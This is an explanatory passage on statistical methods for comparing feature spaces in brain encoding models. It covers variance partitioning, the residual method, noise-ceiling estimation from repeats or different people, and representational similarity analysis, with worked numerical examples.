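Every component starts with a probability of 0.5. If adding it never improves the fit, its probability falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27, and with this penalty more data can't lower it further. If two components are interchangeable and at least one is needed, there are three good models: the first component alone, the second alone, and both together with a penalty of one extra point. Each component then gets a probability of about 0.58, which is close to its starting value, as it should be when the data can't distinguish them.

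In simulations, Xiang and colleagues compared this with simpler ways to decide which components are present. Adding one component at a time to an empty model often detected absent components because they resembled one that was present. Removing one component at a time from the full model, as when calculating unique variance, missed a present component if the others could account for the same responses. Choosing the best model for the whole group of participants, or averaging over all the models weighted by their probabilities, was more reliable.

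A family has to include every combination of spaces, so with many spaces it becomes as unmanageable as a partition. It also gives only the probability of each component, so a researcher still needs a score to know how much of the response each space predicts. The results also depend on the list of candidates. In PcmPy's second simulation, a strong pattern outside the list made some stimuli evoke similar responses, and the analysis wrongly indicated that objects were represented. Adding the pattern to every model in the family fixed the error, but a researcher with real data would have to know about such a pattern to add it.

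### One share for each space

Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoid combinations altogether by fitting one joint model and dividing its score. The joint prediction ŷ is the sum of the predictions ŷᵢ that come from each space. If the responses have a mean of zero, the product measure gives space i the share

R²ᵢ = Σₜ ŷᵢₜ(2yₜ − ŷₜ) / Σₜ yₜ²

where t runs over the held-out data. The shares add up to the R² of the joint model, because Σŷ(2y − ŷ) equals Σy² − Σ(y − ŷ)². The original version of the measure, which multiplies each feature's weight by its correlation with the response, adds up only for least squares on the fitting data.

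Shares can still be negative. Let u and v be two unrelated signals of equal size, let the response be v, and let the features be x₁ = u − v and x₂ = −u + 2v. Their sum predicts the response perfectly. The share of x₁ is −1 and the share of x₂ is 2, which add up to 1 but make little sense as portions of the explained variance. Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that merging or removing feature spaces can sometimes help.

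Another option is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much a space improves the score over all the orders in which one could add the spaces. Guo and colleagues mention it as an alternative to subtracting the score of a model without the space from the score of the full model, because that subtraction assumes that the spaces contribute independently.

The methods disagree even about a response with no noise. For the voxel that responds to real size, they give the following results.

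| Method | Image size | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate R² | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unique variance (shared part: −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product measure | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

All four calculations are correct, but they measure different things: how well a feature space predicts alone, how much worse the model predicts without it, how much of the final prediction comes from it, and how much it adds on average. A figure for a space's "contribution" means little unless the researcher names the method.

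When two spaces are nearly identical, the product measure's shares also depend on how the joint model happens to divide the weight between them. With variance partitioning, the same variance would appear as shared.

### Regressing one space out of another

The residual method removes the overlap before fitting the encoding model. The researcher predicts the features of A from those of B, subtracts the predictions, and uses what is left of A to predict the brain responses. If the models are fit by least squares and scored on the same data, the variance explained is exactly the unique variance of A. With a ridge penalty or held-out data, the two methods can give different results.

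*Comparing Variance Partitioning and the Residual Method for Interpreting Brain Recordings* (Schultheiß, Oota and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods on fMRI recordings of people reading stories. A 985-variable feature space for word meaning predicted responses in the visual cortex, presumably because word meaning correlates with how the words look on the screen. The researchers then controlled for one of two visual descriptions. One counted each of the 26 letters on the screen, and the other described the motion of the text with 4,028 variables.

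Controlling for letters removed nearly all of the false effect of meaning with every method. Controlling for motion worked best with variance partitioning, less well with least-squares residuals, and worst with ridge residuals. The ridge penalty shrinks the predictions of meaning features from motion features, so subtracting those predictions leaves some of the overlap behind. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that meaning explains responses in the visual cortex beyond what motion explains.

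The comparison assumes that a lower score for meaning in the visual cortex is better, so a method that subtracted too much would also do well on it. In the simulations, where the true unique variance was known, variance partitioning slightly overestimated it, while the residual methods tended to underestimate it, and ridge did so more than least squares. Schultheiß and colleagues conclude that both approaches can work, but that users of the residual method must first check how well one space linearly predicts the other.

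*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses a variant that removes the competing feature space from the brain responses as well as from the features, so the score is a share of the remaining variance. If B explains half of a voxel's variance and A adds another 5% of the total, A explains 10% of what remains. Scores from this variant and from an ordinary partition are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

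### Changing only the rival

All of these methods measure a feature space against its rivals, so the result depends on how well the rivals are built. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler) tests how much this matters, using recordings of two people who each saw 10,000 photographs three times. The visual features came from DINOv2, a network trained on images, and stayed the same throughout. For the rival space, the language network MPNet converted a text description of each photograph to numbers. The researchers compared short captions, of about 10 words, with transcripts of spoken descriptions, of about 41 words, which the data set calls narratives.

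For each kind of text, they fitted one banded ridge model to text alone and another to text and vision together, and took the difference in score as vision's added contribution. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling, so the differences are not shares of variance. These results are for the first participant's place-selective areas, the same three areas that Lescroart and colleagues studied.

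| Text | Average words | Text alone | Text and vision | Added by vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | 10.4 | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.095 |
| Four captions | 41.7 | 0.606 | 0.659 | 0.053 |
| Narrative | 41.3 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| First words of the narrative | 10.4 | 0.409 | 0.625 | 0.216 |
| One caption, content words replaced | 10.4 | 0.091 | 0.621 | 0.531 |

Whether captions or narratives left less for vision to add depended on whether their lengths were matched. Vision added slightly more to one caption than to a narrative, by 0.012 in the first participant and 0.015 in the second, which might suggest that narratives capture more of the visual information in these areas. But narratives are about four times as long. When Nadolskis and colleagues joined four captions together to match the length, the difference changed sign, to −0.031 and −0.023. Vision's own contribution stayed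 positive in every case.

Most of the reversal came from the text-only models, because the longer captions predicted the responses better. The models that combined text and vision changed less. The same shift towards captions appeared in all six measured regions, though captions already had the advantage in most of them. The evidence in the place areas is weaker than it looks in the main figures, because the matched result was less consistent there on the 1,000 photographs both people saw.

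Length may not be the whole explanation. Four captions come from different people, who mention some of the same things and some different ones. Even when two passages from the same narrative had the same number of words, vision added about 0.02 more to a passage from the middle than to the opening words. In another test, the number of determiners (words such as "the" and "a") predicted responses in the place areas with a normalised correlation of 0.14 to 0.16, probably because it correlated with something about the pictures or the way people describe them.

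The last row of the table shows how much the competing feature space can affect the result. Replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in a caption with unrelated words made it a poor description of the photograph and raised vision's added contribution to 0.531, although the visual features and the brain responses stayed the same.

### What a partition can support

Positive unique variance on held-out data is evidence that a feature space contains information about the response that a linear model couldn't get from the rival space as built. In the scene areas, 19 object categories predicted something that nine Fourier variables and five distance ranges missed, but another description of Fourier power or spatial layout might have predicted it. Lescroart and colleagues chose simple versions of each account and list others they could have used, such as Gabor wavelets or ratings of how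 open a scene is. Before crediting categories with the difference, a researcher should build the rival in more than one way, as Nadolskis and colleagues did, and report the separate and joint scores along with the subtraction. Unique variance larger than a space's separate score is a sign of suppression.

Unique variance of zero is even weaker evidence. Suppose the researcher adds real size to the model of the voxel that responds to it. Real size alone explains all the variance, but image size and distance together already did, so real size has no unique variance even though the voxel follows it. In this noise-free example, its separate score still identifies it. In real data, where scores are noisy and each space has many features, the difference in scores may be too small to see.

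A large shared part means these stimuli can't separate the accounts, and new stimuli will help more than further analysis of the same data. Lescroart and colleagues recommend natural photographs chosen so that the features of rival spaces correlate less, for example by sampling from a very large online collection. They warn against two easier ways to remove the correlations. Filtering out some spatial frequencies may fail because the visual system is nonlinear and can reintroduce them, much as listeners hear the pitch of a missing low note from its overtones. Restricting the pictures to a narrow range produces models that often predict badly outside it. In a better set, some distant scenes would have no sky or horizon and some close ones would show buildings, so the three accounts would predict different responses to the same picture.

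## How much of a response any model could predict

In the passage experiments, GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the variance in the brain responses. Its activations may describe the sentences poorly, or most of the variance may be noise that no description of a sentence could predict. To tell these cases apart, researchers estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach on the same data. Estimating it requires several responses to each stimulus, from the same person or from different people.

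### The best possible score

Suppose a person sees every test stimulus n times. A voxel's response to stimulus i on repeat j is

yᵢⱼ = sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

*Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* (Kay, Prince and colleagues, 2025) defines the signal sᵢ as the average response that infinitely many repeats of stimulus i would produce, and the noise eᵢⱼ as whatever differs from one repeat to the next. Let S be the variance of the signal across stimuli and N the variance of the noise. If the noise is independent from repeat to repeat, averaging n repeats divides its variance by n, so the averaged responses have a variance of S + N/n.

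A model that depends only on the stimulus can do no better than predict sᵢ exactly. The covariance between the signal and the averaged responses is S, because independent noise adds nothing to it. The best possible correlation is therefore

r_max = S / √(S × (S + N/n)) = √(S / (S + N/n))

If the signal variance is 1, the noise variance is 4 and responses are averaged over four repeats, the noise variance left in the average is 4/4 = 1. The highest correlation any model could reach with the averaged responses is then √(1/2), or about 0.71, which is an r² of 0.5. A model whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with those responses has an r² of 0.25, so it explains half of the explainable variance.

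*Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) derives the same ceiling for the best possible function of the stimulus, so the ceiling applies to deep networks as well as linear regressions.

The number of repeats changes the score even when the model stays the same. This table shows the scores for the model from the example, which always explains half of the signal's variance.

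| Repeats averaged | Best possible r | This model's r | Best possible r² | This model's r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The ceiling therefore depends on the number of repeats. *THINGS-data* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), a collection of brain responses to pictures of objects, provides separate ceilings for different numbers of averaged trials. The ceiling approaches 1 as the number of repeats grows. For an artificial network that always gives the same activations for the same input, it is 1 even with a single presentation.

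Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes the voxel responds to a stimulus in the same way every time. The ceiling applies only to models that use the stimulus alone. The model of cat visual cortex that also received the activity of the surrounding tissue predicted some of the variation between repeats, so it could in principle exceed a ceiling calculated from those repeats.

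### Estimating the ceiling from repeats

Nobody can observe S and N directly. The variance of the averaged responses tends to overestimate S, because averaging leaves some noise behind. If a voxel has no signal and a noise variance of 4, its responses averaged over four repeats still have a variance of 1. Kay and colleagues simulated two voxels with no signal and correlated noise, and the voxels' averaged responses were also correlated. A researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that both voxels respond to the same stimuli.

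One solution is to measure the noise and subtract it. To estimate N, the researcher calculates the variance of the repeats around their mean for each stimulus, then averages these variances over stimuli. Subtracting N/n from the variance of the averaged responses gives S. In the first example, the averages have a variance of 2 and N/n is 1, so S is 1. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) used this approach with a test story that participants heard ten times. The paper gives the ceiling as 1/√(1 + N/(nS)), which is the same formula with S divided out.

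The other common method uses split-half reliability. The researcher divides the repeats into two halves at random, averages the responses within each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across stimuli. Each half has only n/2 repeats, so its averages have a variance of S + 2N/n. The noise in the two halves is independent, so their covariance is S and their correlation is

ρ = S / (S + 2N/n)

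In the example, ρ = 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. This is too low for the full data, because the average of two repeats contains twice as much noise variance as the average of four. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for the difference:

2ρ / (1 + ρ) = S / (S + N/n)

With ρ = 1/3, it gives (2/3)/(4/3) = 1/2, and the square root is 0.71, the same ceiling as before. The estimate from a single random split is unreliable, so researchers average over many splits.

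Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, compared ways to estimate the noise ceiling, using simulated fMRI signals whose true ceiling was known. Estimates from split-half reliability and from the variance between scanning runs were both correct on average, even when the noise was autocorrelated and the voxel's true response changed from run to run, but the split-half estimates varied more. A third method calculated the noise with a formula that assumed no autocorrelation, so when the noise was autocorrelated, it underestimated the noise and set the ceiling too high.

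### A ceiling on r and a ceiling on R²

In the example, the corrected split-half correlation is 0.5. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) shows that this number is the highest share of variance a model could explain, though it is easily mistaken for the highest correlation a model could reach. It estimates the correlation between two full sets of averaged responses, each with its own noise. The noise in each set multiplies the correlation by about 0.71, and 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. A perfect model's predictions contain no measurement noise, so only one of these factors applies, and the highest correlation a model could reach is about 0.71.

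Someone who makes this mistake would compare the example model's correlation of 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.5 and conclude that the model was perfect, when it actually explains half of the explainable variance. Van Bree and colleagues' survey of published studies suggests that this mistaken reading is the most common one.

*Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations* takes the corrected split-half correlation as the upper limit for its models, which predict how dissimilar objects look to people. It measures performance by dividing a model's correlation by this limit and squaring the result. Only the model's correlation should be squared. When the limit is 0.5, squaring it too doubles the apparent share of explained variance.

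The same kind of mistake can happen after a researcher has calculated the ceiling correctly. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *TRIBE*, describe a deep network that predicts fMRI responses to films from the activations of three other networks, for text, sound and video. It placed first among 263 teams in the Algonauts 2025 competition, with an average correlation of 0.21 on films unlike those in its fitting data. To estimate the ceiling, d'Ascoli and colleagues used two films that each participant had watched twice. They correlated the responses from the two viewings in each of 1,000 brain regions and calculated

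r_max = √(2 / (1 + 1/ρ))

which is the square root of the Spearman-Brown formula, as it should be for a correlation. Dividing the model's correlation by this ceiling gave an average of 0.54 ± 0.1 across regions. They concluded that the model captured 54% of the explainable variance.

A correlation divided by its ceiling estimates how closely the predictions follow the noise-free signal, but only its square is a share of variance. The square of 0.54 is 0.29. If the 0.1 is the standard deviation across regions, squaring each region's value before averaging gives 0.30. Either way, the model captured about 30% of the explainable variance. The difference between a correlation and its square is largest at 0.5, so confusing the two matters more here than it would at 0.9, where the square is 0.81.

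This calculation assumes that d'Ascoli and colleagues scored the model against the average of the two viewings, because their formula gives the ceiling for that average. If they scored it against single viewings instead, the ceiling would drop to √ρ, and the model's share of the explainable variance would be higher by a factor of 2/(1 + ρ), which is always less than two.

### When the repeats come from different people

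Many recordings of people watching films or listening to stories include each stimulus only once per person, so researchers use other participants' responses as repeats. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically how well five common estimators perform in this case.

A model of responses averaged over n people has a correlation ceiling of √(S/(S + N/n)), where S is the signal variance and N is the noise variance of a single recording. A researcher who fits a separate model to each person needs the ceiling for a single recording, √(S/(S + N)), which doesn't depend on the number of people. With S = 1 and N = 4, the single-recording ceiling is 0.45.

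| Estimator | Ceiling for | Repeats from one person | Repeats from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance across repeats | Average | Right, given enough stimuli | Too low, by less as n grows |
| Split-half with correction | Average | Right, if all repeats are equally noisy | Too low, by less as n grows |
| One recording against the average of the others | Single recording | Too low, but approaches the ceiling as n grows | Stays too low |
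| One recording against the average of all | Single recording | Usually too high, but approaches the ceiling as n grows | Too low once n is large |
| One recording predicted from the others by regression | Single recording | Too low | Too low in practice |

Noise alone causes some of these errors. If four people have identical signals, with S = 1 and N = 4, correlating one person's responses with the average of the other three gives about 0.29, which is too low because that average is itself noisy. Correlating the person's responses with the average of all four gives about 0.63, which is too high because that average includes the person's own noise. The true ceiling is 0.45. With 16 people the two estimates are closer, at 0.40 and 0.50.

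The other problem is that people's brains differ. Suppose speech and faces come and go independently in a film. The same voxel responds to speech in everyone, but faces raise its response in half the people and lower it by the same amount in the other half. The average over many people follows only speech, so each person's signal correlates with it at only 1/√2, or 0.71, however many people take part. The estimated ceiling for one person falls from 0.45 to 0.32. But an encoding model fitted to that person's data can learn whether faces raise or lower the response, so it could score well above 0.32.

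The ceiling for averaged responses is also too low. In a small group, the people whose response rises with faces may outnumber the others, so the average contains some response to faces that a model could predict. The variance and split-half methods count this predictable part as noise. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. Comparisons of similarity structure use one prediction for everybody, which avoids the problem for single recordings, and they have their own upper and lower ceilings.

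The fifth estimator can in principle handle differences between people, because it predicts one person's voxel from all the voxels of the other people and the regression can combine them in whatever way fits that person. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced it in the 2021 study that found that GPT2-XL explained all the explainable variance in one data set. They repeated the regression with different numbers of people and extrapolated the results to an infinite number. Maier and colleagues, who include Schrimpf, show that the resulting ceiling is still too low. The extrapolation curve levels off too quickly and doesn't account for overfitting, which gets worse as more people add more predictors. This may be why language models so often score above ceilings estimated this way. A low ceiling, as well as shuffled splits, therefore probably contributed to the 2021 result.

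### Simulated and real recordings

Maier and colleagues tested their formulas on simulated voxels, where they knew the true ceiling, and on three real data sets. The first was fMRI from 1,049 voxels in the primary visual cortex of one person, who saw the same 100 photographs in each of 12 sessions. The second was electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, from one person who saw 200 images 80 times each. In the third, 16 people watched a 48-minute episode of the television series *Sherlock* in the scanner, and the analysis covered the primary visual cortex and an area involved in recognising objects.

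In the simulations, the estimates followed the formulas closely. With repeats from one person, the variance and split-half methods matched the true ceiling, except when the signal was weak and there were few repeats. The estimates were then too high, because chance sometimes makes the estimated signal variance negative, and researchers replace those negative values with zero but keep the ones that chance has made too large. When the simulated people differed, all the estimates were too low. The correlation with the average of everyone, which some researchers use as an upper limit, fell below the true ceiling at about eight people.

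The real recordings showed similar patterns, but nobody knows their true ceilings, so we can't tell how large the errors are. Very different amounts of variation between people can produce the same estimates. For the *Sherlock* data, the ceiling for the averaged responses could lie anywhere between the estimate and 1. Even repeats from one person may not be equivalent if electrodes move between sessions or the person responds differently to an image that has become familiar. Noise that repeats share, such as a slow drift, instead raises every estimate. Anything that reliably accompanies the stimulus counts as signal, including a change in heart rate at a particular moment in a film.

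When only a low estimate of the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting the score as an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, with a maximum of 1. For a correlation of 0.3 and an estimated ceiling of 0.4, the interval is 0.3 to 0.75, which means the model explains between 9% and 56% of the explainable variance.

Errors in the ceiling matter even more for shares of variance. Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, estimate the ceiling by correlating each person's responses with the average of the other participants, and divide each feature space's unique variance by the square of that ceiling. Squaring is correct, but it magnifies any error in the ceiling. If the estimated ceiling is 0.32 and the true ceiling is 0.45, the reported share of explainable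 variance will be about twice the true share.

A model's score can also be compared with how well individual people's recordings match the group. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, tested TRIBE's successor on brain recordings from 176 people watching films. Its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the correlation for the median person's own recording. The model is therefore more useful than one more scan for predicting the group, but a single scan is very noisy, so beating it doesn't put the model near the ceiling. If all differences between people count as noise, a median correlation of 0.2 implies a ceiling of about 0.94 for the average of 176 people, and the model would explain roughly 18% of the explainable variance. This estimate is rough because the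 published correlations are themselves averages over the cortex.

### Using a ceiling to compare feature spaces

Normalising by the ceiling doesn't change which feature space scores higher within a voxel. If Fourier power explains 20% of the variance, categories explain 25% and the ceiling on R² is 0.5, the normalised scores are 40% and 50%, which are in the same ratio. Normalising doesn't make the difference more certain either, because it scales the difference and its noise equally.

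The noise ceiling is mainly useful for comparing voxels, regions and data sets with different amounts of noise. Lescroart and colleagues call raw accuracy "difficult to interpret" because a poor prediction may come from a flawed model, a noisy voxel or both. They also used the ceiling to exclude voxels too noisy to test.

Raw scores still matter after normalisation. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues recommend reporting the score and the ceiling together. They give the example of one voxel with a correlation of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.2, and another with a correlation of 0.4 and a ceiling of 0.8. Both have a normalised score of 0.5, but the evidence for the second is far stronger. The ceiling is also an estimate with its own error, so a model can score above it by chance. Antonello and colleagues found normalised correlations greater than 1 in some voxels.

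Normalising can change which feature space has the higher average score across voxels. Suppose one voxel has a ceiling of 0.8 on R² and another has a ceiling of 0.1. Space A scores 0.40 and 0.02 in them, and space B scores 0.30 and 0.06. The raw averages are 0.21 for A and 0.18 for B. After division by the ceilings, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.49 for B. Space B now scores higher because the noisy voxel counts as much as the clean one, even though its scores and its ceiling are the least reliable numbers in the calculation.

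A ceiling also shows how much room there is for a better model. If the best feature space explains 90% of the explainable variance in a voxel, no new description of the stimuli can add much. If it explains 30%, a space that the researcher didn't try might do much better. But some of the gap may come from the fit rather than the features. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues simulated responses from 128 features and then fitted a ridge model with the same features to 126 stimuli. Even with the best possible penalty, the model didn't reach the ceiling. With a strong penalty, it still fell short with 1,260 stimuli.

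## Comparing feature spaces by their similarity structure

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini introduced in 2008, can compare a feature space with a brain region without fitting any weights. It therefore avoids the estimation error that can keep even an encoding model with the right features below the noise ceiling. The researcher finds which stimuli evoke similar responses in the region, then checks whether those stimuli are also similar in the feature space. Because RSA doesn't require matching voxels to features, it can also compare a person with a monkey, or a brain region with a layer of an artificial network.

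### From responses to distances

Suppose a volunteer sees four photographs: a cow nearby, a cow far away, a bus nearby and a bus far away. A region with two voxels gives the responses (4, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 4). Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, divide RSA into three steps:

1. Calculate how differently the region responds to each pair of stimuli, and collect the results in a representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).
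2. Build an RDM from each feature space and score how well it matches the region's RDM.
3. Test whether the scores of the feature spaces differ by more than chance.

One simple measure of dissimilarity is the squared difference between two responses, averaged over voxels. For the two cows it is ((4 − 3)² + (1 − 1)²)/2 = 0.5. The whole RDM is

| | Near cow | Far cow | Near bus | Far bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
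| Near cow | 0 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Far cow | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Near bus | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Far bus | 9 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The table is symmetric and its diagonal is always zero, so four stimuli give only six useful numbers. In general, n stimuli give n(n − 1)/2.

We can compare the region's RDM with the RDMs of two feature spaces that have one variable each. The category space codes cows as 1 and buses as 0, so its RDM has a 0 for the two pairs that share a category and a 1 for the other four. The distance space codes near as 0 and far as 1, so its RDM has a 0 for the two pairs at the same distance and a 1 for the other four. Across the six pairs, the region's RDM correlates at 0.89 with the category RDM and at −0.45 with the distance RDM, so the category space matches the region's similarity structure better.

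The two model RDMs correlate at −0.5 with each other because no two of these photographs agree in both kind and distance. A region that follows one feature therefore gets a negative score on the other, so this region's negative score doesn't mean that it ignores distance.

The score also depends on how the researcher compares the RDMs. Pearson's correlation ignores scale and offset. Cosine similarity ignores scale but keeps the zero point, and gives 0.96 for category and 0.52 for distance. Keeping the zero point can be useful because a feature space that puts two stimuli at distance zero predicts that the region cannot distinguish them. Rank correlations use only the order of the distances, so they need the weakest assumptions but discard information that could separate two similar models.

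### The second-moment matrix

The RDM comes from a simpler table. Let U hold the region's noise-free responses, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each of P voxels. The second-moment matrix is

G = UUᵀ/P

Each entry is the inner product of the responses to two stimuli, divided by the number of voxels. For the near cow and far cow it is (4 × 3 + 1 × 1)/2 = 6.5. The squared distance between stimuli i and k is then

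dᵢₖ = Gᵢᵢ − 2Gᵢₖ + Gₖₖ

which for the two cows gives 8.5 − 13 + 5 = 0.5, as before. The RDM contains slightly less information than G, because adding the same response to every stimulus changes G but not the distances. If the researcher first subtracts the average response from every row of U, each table can be calculated from the other.

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, show why G is a useful summary of a region. Any variable one might decode can be written as a column f with one number per stimulus. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every voxel, the quality of the best linear decoder for f depends only on fᵀGf. In the example, fᵀGf is 25 for the column that separates cows from buses, (1, 1, −1, −1), and 1 for the column that separates near from far, (1, −1, 1, −1). The region therefore carries both category and distance, but category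 far more strongly.

### Three methods, one matrix

A ridge encoding model also makes a prediction about G. Read as a prior, the ridge penalty gives each voxel's weights b a normal distribution with variance v. A voxel responds to stimulus i with xᵢ·b and to stimulus k with xₖ·b, where xᵢ and xₖ are the rows of the feature table X. Averaged over that distribution, the product of the two responses is v(xᵢ·xₖ), so the model predicts

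G = vXXᵀ

This is the kernel from banded ridge regression, multiplied by v. With a separate penalty for each space, the prediction becomes v₁X₁X₁ᵀ + v₂X₂X₂ᵀ + ….

Pattern component modelling (PCM) uses the same prediction but never estimates the weights. It treats the measured responses of one voxel to all the stimuli as a single draw from a normal distribution with covariance

V = sG + σ²I

where G comes from the feature space, s is the strength of the signal and σ² is the variance of the noise. With one measurement per stimulus, the log-likelihood of the data is, apart from a constant,

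−(P/2) log|V| − ½ Σⱼ yⱼᵀV⁻¹yⱼ

where yⱼ holds the responses of voxel j. Every fixed model has the same two free parameters, s and σ², however many features it contains. A researcher can therefore compare the likelihoods of models with 10 and 10,000 features on the same data, without a held-out set. The comparison of model families described earlier uses likelihoods of this kind.

RSA compares distances that can be computed from G, so encoding models with a ridge penalty, PCM and RSA all test hypotheses about the same matrix.

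Ordinary least squares, by contrast, puts no limit on the size of the weights, so it tests only which response profiles the features can produce, not how common each profile should be. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte simulated recordings of five finger movements, 31 combinations of fingers and 96 pictures, and counted how often each method identified the model that had generated the data. For least squares, they first reduced each model to its strongest components. Least squares did best with only 2, 3 and 5 components respectively, and fell to chance when there were as many components as the stimuli allowed, because every model could then fit any response. Ridge models improved with more components. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte conclude that the ridge penalty is part of the hypothesis under test.

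In the same simulations, PCM chose the right model most often, by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points over ridge encoding models and by 1.5 to 3.0 points over the best form of RSA. PCM had an advantage because the simulated data met all its assumptions. The best form of RSA took into account that large distances are noisier than small ones and that two distances sharing a stimulus have related errors. In the two larger designs, RSA with simple correlations was about 10 points less accurate.

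### Rotating and stretching the features

If two feature spaces predict the same G, none of the three methods can tell them apart. Suppose an animal visits three places in a box, with positions A = (0, 0), B = (3, 0) and C = (0, 4), measured along the walls as x and y. Another researcher measures position along the diagonals instead, which rotates the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (y − x)/√2

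The coordinates of B become (2.12, −2.12) and those of C become (2.83, 2.83), but the distances between the places stay the same. In general, a rotation R has the property RRᵀ = I, so

(XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

The two feature spaces predict the same RDM and have the same likelihood. Ridge regression also makes the same predictions from both, including for new stimuli, because its weights rotate along with the features and keep the same length.

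Multiplying x by ten has a very different effect.

| Squared distance | x and y | Rotated by 45 degrees | x multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 9 | 9 | 900 |
| A to C | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| B to C | 25 | 25 | 916 |

Stretching x moves A and B, which were the closest pair, far apart. The stretch doesn't change the predictions of a least-squares model, but in a ridge model it weakens the penalty on x a hundredfold, so the original and stretched spaces are different hypotheses. The stretched one predicts that responses vary ten times as much with x as with y for the same distance moved in the original space.

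This bears on the dispute over action values, because the sum and difference of Q₁ and Q₂ are Q₁ and Q₂ rotated by 45 degrees and scaled by √2. If the two variables within each pair have equal strength, neither a ridge penalty nor RSA can distinguish the pairs.

This equivalence holds even when the features are correlated. The features (10x + y)/√2 and (10x − y)/√2 are both mostly x and correlate strongly when x and y vary by similar amounts, but they predict exactly the same G as 10x and y. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte warn against interpreting the particular features of the best-scoring model, especially in maps of feature weights across the cortex, because a rotated set could produce a very different map with the same score.

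Two populations of neurons can also share a second-moment matrix while their cells behave differently. For example, one population might have four neurons that follow x, −x, y and −y, and another might have four that follow u, −u, v and −v. A decoder that reads all four neurons recovers x equally well from either population, but a cell that receives input from only one neuron can obtain x only from the first. To tell the populations apart, a researcher has to look at how the weights are distributed across neurons, beyond their variances and covariances. Similarly, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) reports that standard measures of alignment between two systems can stay the same even when the organisation of the neurons' responses is fundamentally different.

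A strong feature can also hide a weak one. An RDM built from 10x alone has squared distances of 900, 0 and 900, which correlate at more than 0.999 with the last column of the table. RSA on such a region would barely detect y, even if the animal needs y as much as x to navigate.

### Fitting the strength of each feature

A researcher often does not know how strongly a region represents each feature. Squared distances add up across features, so the RDM for x and y together can be written as

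D = w₁Dₓ + w₂D_y

with weights of zero or more that the researcher fits to the data. Weights of 100 and 1 correspond to multiplying x by ten. This adds the flexibility that banded ridge regression gets from separate penalties, but it needs only one weight per feature space for the whole region. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, fitted weights to components of nine vision networks in this way.

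A model with fitted weights has to be tested on held-out data. Schütt and colleagues fit the weights to the distances among one set of stimuli in one group of people, and test them on the distances among other stimuli in other people. Distances between a fitting stimulus and a test stimulus are not used. With 40 stimuli in five folds, each test set has eight stimuli and therefore 28 distances. A full cycle tests the model on only 140 of the 780 distances, so the score depends on which stimuli share a fold. Repeating the cycle with new random folds and correcting for the variation between cycles removes this source of uncertainty from the error estimate.

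Fitted models may also be needed to account for how brain activity is measured. A voxel averages over many neurons, which can change the RDM. When Schütt and colleagues simulated voxels from the layers of AlexNet, some models that ignored this averaging systematically led to the wrong layer. Models fitted by selecting among several amounts of averaging worked much better.

### How certain is the ranking?

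Each of the 40 stimuli appears in 39 of the 780 distances, so a test that treats the distances as independent would give far too much confidence in its result. Comparing the two models' scores across people avoids this mistake, but the result applies only to the stimuli in the experiment.

Schütt and colleagues used simulations to show why model comparisons need to account for the choice of stimuli. They simulated two models that were equally good on a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a smaller sample from the pool. By chance, one model usually fits any particular sample slightly better. Tests that accounted only for differences between people gave false positives in up to 60% of experiments with 40 people, when the intended rate was 5%. Adding people made this worse because it measured the chance advantage more precisely.

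The bootstrap estimates how much a score would vary if the experiment were repeated. Researchers draw a new set of stimuli from the original set, with replacement, and recalculate the scores, thousands of times. When a stimulus appears more than once in a draw, they leave out the distance between its copies, which every model would correctly predict as zero.

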